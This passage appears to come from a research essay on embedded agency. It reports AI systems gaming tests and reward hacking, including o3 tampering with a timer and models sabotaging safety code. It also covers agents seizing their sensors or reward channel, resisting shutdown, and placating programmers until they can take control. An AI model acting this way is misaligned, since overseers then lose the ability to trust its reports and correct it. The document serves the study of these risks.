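where $h$ ranges over the histories that its program experiences and $d$ over the complete lives that could follow from $h$. The best-off copy determines the loss, and if its life ends early, the agent assumes the worst continuation. Death is therefore never better than any way of living on. Other selfish losses are possible, but the principle makes death the worst outcome for all of them, which Kosoy and Appel note is a reason to expect a selfish agent to resist shutdown. Extra copies can never make things worse, nor can an extra world cut off from this one, even if it is full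 of misery.

People's preferences seem different, since many can imagine a world worse than no world at all. Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses, starting with the one they found most plausible:

- People are not perfect physicalists, and they need another theory.
- Something is wrong with the formalism.
- Nobody can be certain what follows death, so a wish to die may reflect a belief in some kind of afterlife.
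- The principle is correct, and people should accept its odd consequences.

They also argued that a machine following the principle on a person's behalf would usually serve that person well. It would go wrong if it had to choose between the end of everything and something worse, or if it created several separate worlds and some of them were terrible. They thought the machine would face the first choice only after something else had gone badly wrong, and would usually have no reason to create such worlds. This is an argument about likely situations, not a proof, and Kosoy continued to regard the principle as the strongest objection to the theory.

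### The conservative transform

In April 2025 Marcus Ogren published a modified version, with mathematics by Kosoy, that drops the principle. Ogren's conservative bridge transform starts from the original result, keeps only the contributions in which the world runs as little as possible, and then adds whatever condition 2 requires for consistency. Under this version, a program does not run unless the hypothesis requires it to.

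Under the conservative transform, the program is certainly idle once somebody cuts the lamp's wire. Cutting the wire lowers the loss of an agent that wants the program idle from at least 0.7 to 0, so this agent now has a reason to cut it. A machine could therefore want a painful computation to stop. A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to judge its situation by its best-off copy.

Kosoy and Appel had already considered keeping only these extreme contributions in 2021, but regarded it as an easy way to avoid the problem. They warned that it makes the transform inconsistent when an agent moves to a finer description, and expected this to harm learning in some way.

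A small example shows the inconsistency. Suppose a coarse hypothesis has a single physical state, "the building exists", and leaves the program's output open. Nothing in this description depends on the output, so under the conservative transform the program certainly does not run. A finer description of the same building includes a lamp that lights exactly when the output is 1, and now the program certainly runs. An agent that moves from the coarse description to the finer one has only learned more detail, yet it has to give up something it was certain of. The original transform leaves both possibilities open at first and narrows them down later.

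Ogren gives a similar counterexample for an agent that learns a program's output without changing its description of physics. Under the conservative transform, the program is certainly not running before the agent learns the output and certainly running afterwards.

Under the conservative transform, mixtures and overlaps of valid hypotheses are still valid, and applying the transform to a valid hypothesis gives the same hypothesis back. A hypothesis is valid if nobody can know a program's output unless the world runs it. Kosoy thinks that the old principle still limits what an agent can learn, because evidence can show that a program runs but can never show with confidence that it does not. This limit appeared in the agent's values under the original transform, whereas under the conservative one the agent assumes that programs are not running and may be wrong. Such errors matter most to an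 agent that wants to prevent suffering it can't see.

### What nobody has proved

A theory of learning should include a bound on regret, which is how much more loss an agent incurs than if it had known the truth from the start. Solomonoff induction has a bound on its total error. Infra-Bayesian physicalism had no comparable result in 2021, and in 2022 Kosoy confirmed to Filan that they had not proved any loss bounds. Kosoy expected a simple bound to hold, under which an agent that could learn which world it is in from an experiment that adds almost no loss would do about as well as if it had known from the start. In 2025 Ogren still called the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest gap in infra-Bayesian physicalism.

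So the claim that physicalist agents learn faster because their hypotheses don't have to specify the agent's location is a conjecture. Nobody has written down a standard simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses either, although Kosoy thinks it would not be hard to build one like Solomonoff's. Without one, the two methods can't be compared bit for bit, as the programs for a camera and a simulation could be.

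The original definitions cover only finite sets of programs and states. If the lamp's brightness can vary continuously, the light from the two outputs could become more and more similar until it is identical, and only then would the program jump from running to possibly idle. The transform has no such jumps when all the sets are finite.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the transform to quantum mechanics, a further test because a quantum world does not have an ordinary probability distribution over states. The paper describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative". Kosoy explained to Filan that each measurable quantity has the probabilities that quantum theory gives it, while the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about how the quantities are correlated. Kosoy believed that this reproduces the usual predictions, but at the time of the interview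 had written out the details only for simple cases. The proofs relied partly on the monotonicity principle, so they would need reworking for the conservative transform.

Other work concerns worst-case beliefs in general. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes performance guarantees in general environments as the main motivation for infra-Bayesianism, and uses examples to explore the limits of such learning. In the year after the physicalist theory appeared, Kosoy worked mostly on regret bounds for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Later publications include a 2025 journal article on bandits with imprecise probabilities and a 2026 conference paper on learners that may give several predictions at once, both cited in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026).

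Aryal and colleagues (2026) report in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that infra-Bayesian agents are more robust in the worst case than classical ones, as expected given that they plan for the worst case. This result concerns the decision rule, not the bridge transform, so it provides no evidence about whether an agent can find itself in a physical description.

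Kosoy has also proposed a definition of learning for physicalist agents that gives up part of the original aim. An agent can't in general learn which physical world it lives in, because some experiments are fatal or irreversible, but it can safely learn mathematics by running programs on a computer it trusts. In this proposal, the agent spends a training phase only running such programs, then acts on its prior over physical worlds, which training leaves unchanged. The definition requires the agent to satisfy a regret bound, and nobody has yet shown which agents can. If this is the best a physicalist agent can do, its beliefs about how computation and physics are related will depend heavily on its prior, as they did for a learner with explicit bridge hypotheses.

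## Whether an agent protects its sensors or the world

An agent can often change how its percepts correspond to the world. A robot that can reach its own camera can wipe the lens, cover it, or mount a photograph in front of it. Its choice depends on its goal and on how it believes the camera's readings relate to the room.

Soares imagines an agent that watches a video stream and earns reward only while smiling human faces are on the screen. A very capable agent would probably put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure it stayed there. *Environmental goals* describes the same problem with a machine that should put an apricot on a plate. As long as the reward signal is on exactly when an apricot is there, learning to switch on the signal and learning to supply apricots are the same. They differ once the machine finds another way to switch on the signal.

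### Goals and assumed mappings

Suppose a cup is on the floor and success is worth 10 units to the robot. Lifting the cup onto the table works nine times out of ten, with 2 units deducted for effort. The robot can instead block its camera's view with a photograph of a cup on a table, with 1 unit deducted, and the camera then always shows a cup on a table.

| What the robot wants | What it believes about the camera | Value of lifting | Value of the photograph |
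|---|---|---|---|
| The camera to report a cup | A photograph changes the report | 7 | 9 |
| A cup on the table | A photograph changes the report but not the table | 7 | −1 |
| Either | The report always matches the table, and the robot has never tried a photograph | 7 | −1 |
| Either | The report always matches the table, and the robot has seen a photograph followed by "cup" | 7 | 9 |

The robot in the first row seizes its sensor because its goal is the reading. The robot in the second row wants something in the world, and it has a reason to keep its camera accurate because it would misplace cups with a dirty lens. Bensinger's imaginary agent Cai reasons the same way. Cai wants more grey tiles in its grid, and its bridge hypothesis links its percepts to the tile at the middle left. If that tile failed, Cai's beliefs would no longer track the grid and it would make fewer grey tiles, so Cai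 protects the tile.

The robot in the third row has a bridge axiom, so it is certain of the mapping between its percepts and the world. It neglects its camera, and will let paint splash on the lens, because its model doesn't allow for a false report. Its goal makes no difference, since it can't represent a case where the camera reports a cup that isn't there.

The last row has the same axiom, but the robot has now seen the photograph work and concludes that photographs put cups on tables. Bensinger raised this possibility when a commenter, Adele_L, suggested that an agent separated from its environment could still want paperclips to exist in the world, and not just want to see them. Bensinger agreed that someone could build such an agent, but feared that it might hack its camera because it believed this would change the world. Its behavior would then look the same from outside as that of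 the robot that only cares about the report.

A single agent can take control of one part of its sensory apparatus and neglect another. AIXI, for example, can learn that a photograph changes the symbols on its tape, but it has no hypothesis about the hardware that reads them. V_V, another commenter, pointed out that AIXI could still treat its own destruction as a world state that yields no further reward. Bensinger accepted this, but the agent would have to learn which states those are without entering one. V_V thought that this requires supervision or a prior suited to the particular environment.

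### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives several ideal agents a way to rewrite their own percepts. With each action, the agent sends a program $d$ to a "delusion box" between it and the environment. If the environment produces the observation $o^e$, the agent receives $d(o^e)$. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a similar function for rewards, where a sensor stuck at 1 returns 1 whatever the true reward is. In both cases the function is part of the bridge rule, and the agent can influence it.

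The four agents plan as AIXI does but want different things. The first wants reward, which here lies between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be its probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, since the agent can set its reward to 1. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

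$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

This threshold is 67% for an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5, and 91% for one that expects 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach the confidence it needs.

The second agent wants to reach a goal, which it recognises by its observations, and the value it places on success halves with each step of delay. If the box could fake success in 3 steps and honest work would take 10, the agent uses the box once it gives the box a probability of working above $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%. So an agent with a long task needs very little confidence in the box to prefer it.

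The third agent wants to predict its next observation. It programs the box to send something predictable, because the real environment could still surprise it. The fourth agent wants knowledge, so it looks for observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can. The box returns only what the agent programmed it to, so the agent learns nothing from it about the environment behind the box. Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge seeker will not use the box consistently. Their argument is about a version that already knows its true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

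Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, has observed that these arguments are not complete proofs. The knowledge-seeking agent is also little help to a designer who wants cups on tables, because it pursues only knowledge.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only alternative code is a "simpleton" that always sets the box's output to zero. The reward seeker gets full reward from the box as long as its code survives, so its best behaviour is that of an agent that only wants to survive. It overwrites only the reward, so it can still watch for danger through its other observations. The prediction seeker has to overwrite all its observations. Looking out for threats would cause prediction errors, so it may prefer not to. An agent that has taken control of its reward signal can therefore still guard its other sensors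 carefully.

### Goals about a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that agents should compute utility from their model of the environment. The agent first spends a training period learning a model $q$ from its history $h$ of actions and observations. Its utility is then

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z),$$

where $z$ is a possible history of the environment's hidden states. The agent infers the hidden states from its observations and then values those states.

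In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a variable $s$, either true or false, that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores a point whenever its last action matches the current value of $s$. It normally observes $s$ directly, but it can override its sensor and choose the reading itself. If it leaves the sensor alone, it knows the next value in three steps out of four and has to guess in the fourth, so it scores $(1+1+1+0.5)/4=0.875$ on average. If it always overrides the sensor, it has to guess at every step and scores 0.5 on average. The agent therefore leaves the sensor alone.

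This works because the agent's model represents the variable and the sensor reading separately. The agent can learn to tell them apart by experiment. If it overrides the sensor for a step or two and then stops, the reading returns to its earlier value, so something other than the sensor must have stored that value.

In the other example, the agent scores by matching a variable that it never observes. It can infer this variable from the two it does observe because all three follow a fixed cycle, apart from a 1% chance of a glitch at each step. A blinded agent could rely on the cycle for a while, but the chance of no glitch in 100 steps is 37%. Hibbard concludes that such agents keep their sensors reliable because they need accurate estimates. The same reasoning implies that in a world without chance events, an agent with a complete model no longer needs its sensors, so its goal gives it no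 reason to protect them.

Hibbard also proves that the agent won't swap its utility function for one that is easier to satisfy. The proof assumes that the environment can't alter the agent's program and that the agent modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement. An embedded reasoner can't count on the first assumption.

The designers still have to state the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, such as "the environment variable that is not observed", and having the agent find the part of its model that fits. The specification may fit no part of the model, or several. Hibbard's summary page, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that the model has to be accurate, since a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair.

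*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) classifies the delusion box as tampering with the inputs to the reward function and treats Hibbard's approach as a remedy. AI safety researcher Michael Cohen objects that this remedy requires designers to supply a world model in advance, which nobody can do for the real world.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

Designers who can't write down a goal often try to teach it with rewards, and the agent then has to work out what the rewards depend on. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne analysed this case in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, in The Conversation, uses the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number,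 and the agent receives it as its reward.

The agent could model its past rewards as the number on the box or as the number in front of the camera. Both models fit every reward so far, and more ordinary experience won't favour either. The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the model in which rewards follow the box. From then on, the agent tries to control what is in front of the camera.

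Whether the agent runs the experiment depends on how much reward it expects to gain. Suppose that the box shows 0.6 on average, that the agent gives the camera model a probability of 10%, and that it must give up half a unit of reward to arrange a paper with a 1 on it. If the camera model is right, the paper adds an average of 0.4 to each later reward. An agent that plans 1,000 steps ahead expects to gain $0.1\times0.4\times1000=40$, which is 80 times what it gives up. An agent that plans only ten steps ahead expects to gain 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 it would give up, so it doesn't run the experiment.

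Covering the camera once is harmless, but Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to go much further. It could always make a reward of 1 slightly more secure by using more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. It would then compete with humanity for every joule, and if it were capable enough it would win. The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen defends one by one in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

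1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It isn't strongly biased in advance against the model in which reward comes from the sensor.
4. The experiment costs little, whichever model is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
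6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

The third assumption is about the prior over bridges. Cohen thinks it would fail for an agent that has only ever played chess. "The world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is a very short hypothesis. The rival sensor hypothesis is much longer, because it has to describe the Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell in that computer. An agent that works in the real world needs a model of the Earth anyway, so for that agent the sensor hypothesis is only a little longer than the intended one. It could even be shorter, because "how good the world is" may be harder to define than a memory cell. Cohen estimated a 25% chance that the assumption fails for at least 35% of the most advanced agents, a figure deliberately generous to optimists.

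A short planning horizon weakens the fourth assumption, as in the ten-step example. Cohen mentions short horizons as a possible approach to safety, but expects that many people will want agents that plan far ahead.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

All of this assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, disputed this for a common way of training neural networks. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. In one example, a reward optimizer whose task is eating pizza would skip the pizza if it could get the reward anyway.

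A 2023 note limits Turner's essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. In these methods, a training program lets the network act, calculates a reward, and adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to a high reward become more probable. The network need not receive the reward as an input. If all its rewards came from putting real apricots on plates, training has strengthened whatever computations lead it to do that, and those computations may not involve the reward signal. Cohen's agent has a model of where reward comes from and plans to get more of it, whereas Turner's network may never have formed such a model.

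Cohen answers with agents that have to learn from reward while acting. Suppose an agent plays a series of new video games and gets 50 tries at each. To do well, it must test ideas about what earns points and then do whatever earns them. Cohen argues that an agent with this strategy would also find it effective elsewhere. This is a good argument that a capable agent will be *able* to pursue reward deliberately, but a weaker one that it will do so whenever it can. People who are good at working out how to win unfamiliar games don't usually treat the rest of life as a source of points.

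A commenter on Cohen's essay gave the example of a monk who foresees that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation. The monk still declines it because he knows it would replace his current goals. Cohen responds to examples from human life by arguing that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because evolution gave them innate drives that rewards did not teach. That makes people poor evidence about trained networks in either direction.

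The commenter doubted that the two sides disagree about what agents will do to the source of their rewards. Turner's essay includes a remark by Quintin Pope that an AI would probably want control over its reward button even if it didn't value reward, because whoever presses the button can change its goals through training. An agent with a goal about apricots, for example, might seize the button to protect that goal.

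### Translating a goal into a new physics

Suppose that training does produce an agent with goals about the world. Soares assumes a goal that seems easy to state: make as much diamond as possible. The score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But the agent's world model is a program with symbols on a tape, and somebody has to say which symbols represent atoms. Physics is also quantum mechanical, so an accurate model contains things that behave roughly like the atoms in the definition, with many borderline cases. Soares calls the task of finding the goal's terms in the model "ontology identification".

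The agent therefore needs a second translation besides its bridge rule, from the physical model to the terms of its goal. A wrong bridge rule leads to wrong forecasts, which the agent can check against its percepts. But if its goal is to make diamond and it has misidentified diamond, its forecasts can still be perfect. It could keep making the wrong substance unless someone who knows what the designers meant corrects it.

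The translation can also fail after the agent has used it successfully for years. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). When an agent replaces its model of the world, its goal may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc proposed looking for a mapping between the states of the old and new models that preserves, as nearly as possible, how the states respond to the agent's actions. The agent can then value each new state as it valued the corresponding old one.

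A simplified version shows what can go wrong. A robot believes that a corridor has three positions, that each step moves it one position, and that a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It wants to be at position 3, the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has six positions, and has to match each of them to one of the old three. It can compare two ways of matching them by checking a step left and a step right from each of the six positions, twelve cases in all, and counting how often the result contradicts the old model.

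Four ways of matching the new positions to the old ones contradict the old model in only three cases each, while the obvious choice, dividing the corridor evenly with two new positions for each old one, contradicts it in four. These four matchings all pair a single new position with the old position 2, but they differ in which one, so the goal can be the last one, two, three or four positions of the corridor. If it is the last four, a robot that starts at the left-hand wall can stop after two steps, well short of the right-hand end. The robot can't work out from its old beliefs about movement which of the four matchings its designers would have wanted.

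De Blanc's method allows a state to correspond to several others with different probabilities, so it can make finer distinctions than an all-or-nothing match would. But it matches states only by how they behave, and two things can behave alike in the agent's model even though people value them very differently. Infra-Bayesian physicalism defines values over computations, so they don't have to be translated again for each new theory of physics.

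### Asking a learned model about the diamond

Training produces a neural network's world model, which engineers see only as a very large set of numbers. In December 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center posed the translation problem for such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK).

In their story, an AI operates the doors and robot arms of a vault that contains a diamond, and the owner watches through a camera. Part of the AI is a predictor, a network that has learned to forecast the video that would follow any sequence of actions. Some sequences end with a thief taking the diamond and leaving a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video looks as it would if the diamond were safe. The predictor may well represent the theft internally, since forecasting the video required working out what would happen in the vault. The owner would like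 to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

The engineers therefore train a second network, a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions in ordinary language, using cases where people are sure of the answer. Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training: one that translates what the predictor represents about the diamond, and one that infers and reports what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the camera is misleading, and the training data contain no such cases because people can't label them correctly. This is the same choice as the one between the magic box and the camera, except that the sensor now includes the human judge.

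Favouring the simpler reporter doesn't reliably select the honest one. If the predictor represents the world in unfamiliar terms, the honest reporter needs a long translation, which may get longer as the predictor becomes more capable. The reporter that imitates a person needs only a model of what people conclude from videos, which stays about the same size. The ELK report considers penalties on complexity, computing time and other features of the reporter, and for each it describes a case where the imitating reporter could still be selected. These cases are hypothetical, so they show that the penalties aren't guaranteed to work, but not how often they would fail in practice.

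Fabien Roger and colleagues studied this question experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four sets of text examples, each example with several measurements meant to show whether some outcome happened. In some examples, the measurements are all positive because something has interfered with them. A language model first learns to predict the measurements. The researchers then use the model to sort the examples with all-positive measurements into those where the outcome really happened and those where it didn't. Their techniques did better than simple baselines on most of the sets but fell short of the best possible score. This suggests that the networks often contain usable information for telling real outcomes from tampering, at least for the kinds of tampering the researchers designed.

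### Passing the check instead of doing the task

By 2025 researchers had observed AI systems that satisfied the check without doing the task. Programming is the usual setting, because a test program decides automatically whether the work is acceptable and often runs on the same computer as the AI.

METR's June 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* found that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one run, o3 had to make a piece of code faster. Instead, it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, and interfered with how the program measured time.

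*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures cheating by altering the automatic checks on programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions always fails, so every pass counts as cheating and no one has to judge individual cases. In the version that changes a single expected value slightly, GPT-5 passed 76% of the harder tasks. Cheating rates vary so much between models and tasks that these results for 2025 models are weak evidence about newer systems.

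These results confirm the warnings about sensors in one respect. Systems under pressure to produce a good reading do find ways to produce it without the thing it stands for, even when instructed not to. This behaviour doesn't show which mapping the system holds. A model that rewrites a test may have a passing test as its goal, like the robot whose goal is for the camera to report a cup. It may equate a pass with a finished task, like the robot that believes photographs produce cups. Or it may have no such goal and be repeating a kind of action that training happened to reinforce. The last possibility fits Turner's account, in which training can reward cheating for a long time without making reward the goal.

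METR asked o3 whether its behaviour in a case like these matched what the user wanted, and it answered no ten times out of ten. If those answers are accurate, the model could distinguish a passing result from a finished task, which counts against the idea that it had merged the two. But METR asked afterwards, and a network can answer a question correctly without using that knowledge while it works. The answers are also self-reports, and inferring what lies behind a report is the weak point in research on the rubber hand illusion too.

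Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) gives more direct evidence that models can cheat in the same way but differ internally. Researchers trained a model in programming environments where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly elsewhere, and in one test it tried to sabotage the code for a safety project 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat, but most of the bad behaviour elsewhere disappeared. Counting cheats in the programming tasks would not have distinguished the two models.

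A better experiment would give the system a chance to improve its own check. Suppose a coding agent discovers that its test suite passes a broken program, and it has the time and permission to fix the suite. An agent that wants working programs has a reason to repair it, one that wants passes has a reason not to, and one that takes every pass as proof of success sees nothing to repair. Leaving the suite alone would therefore suggest that the agent is one of the last two kinds. Repairing it would be weaker evidence of the first kind if the agent thought somebody was watching. Soares expects a capable reward seeker to keep its programmers happy as long as it believes they control the reward, while it looks for a way to take control itself.
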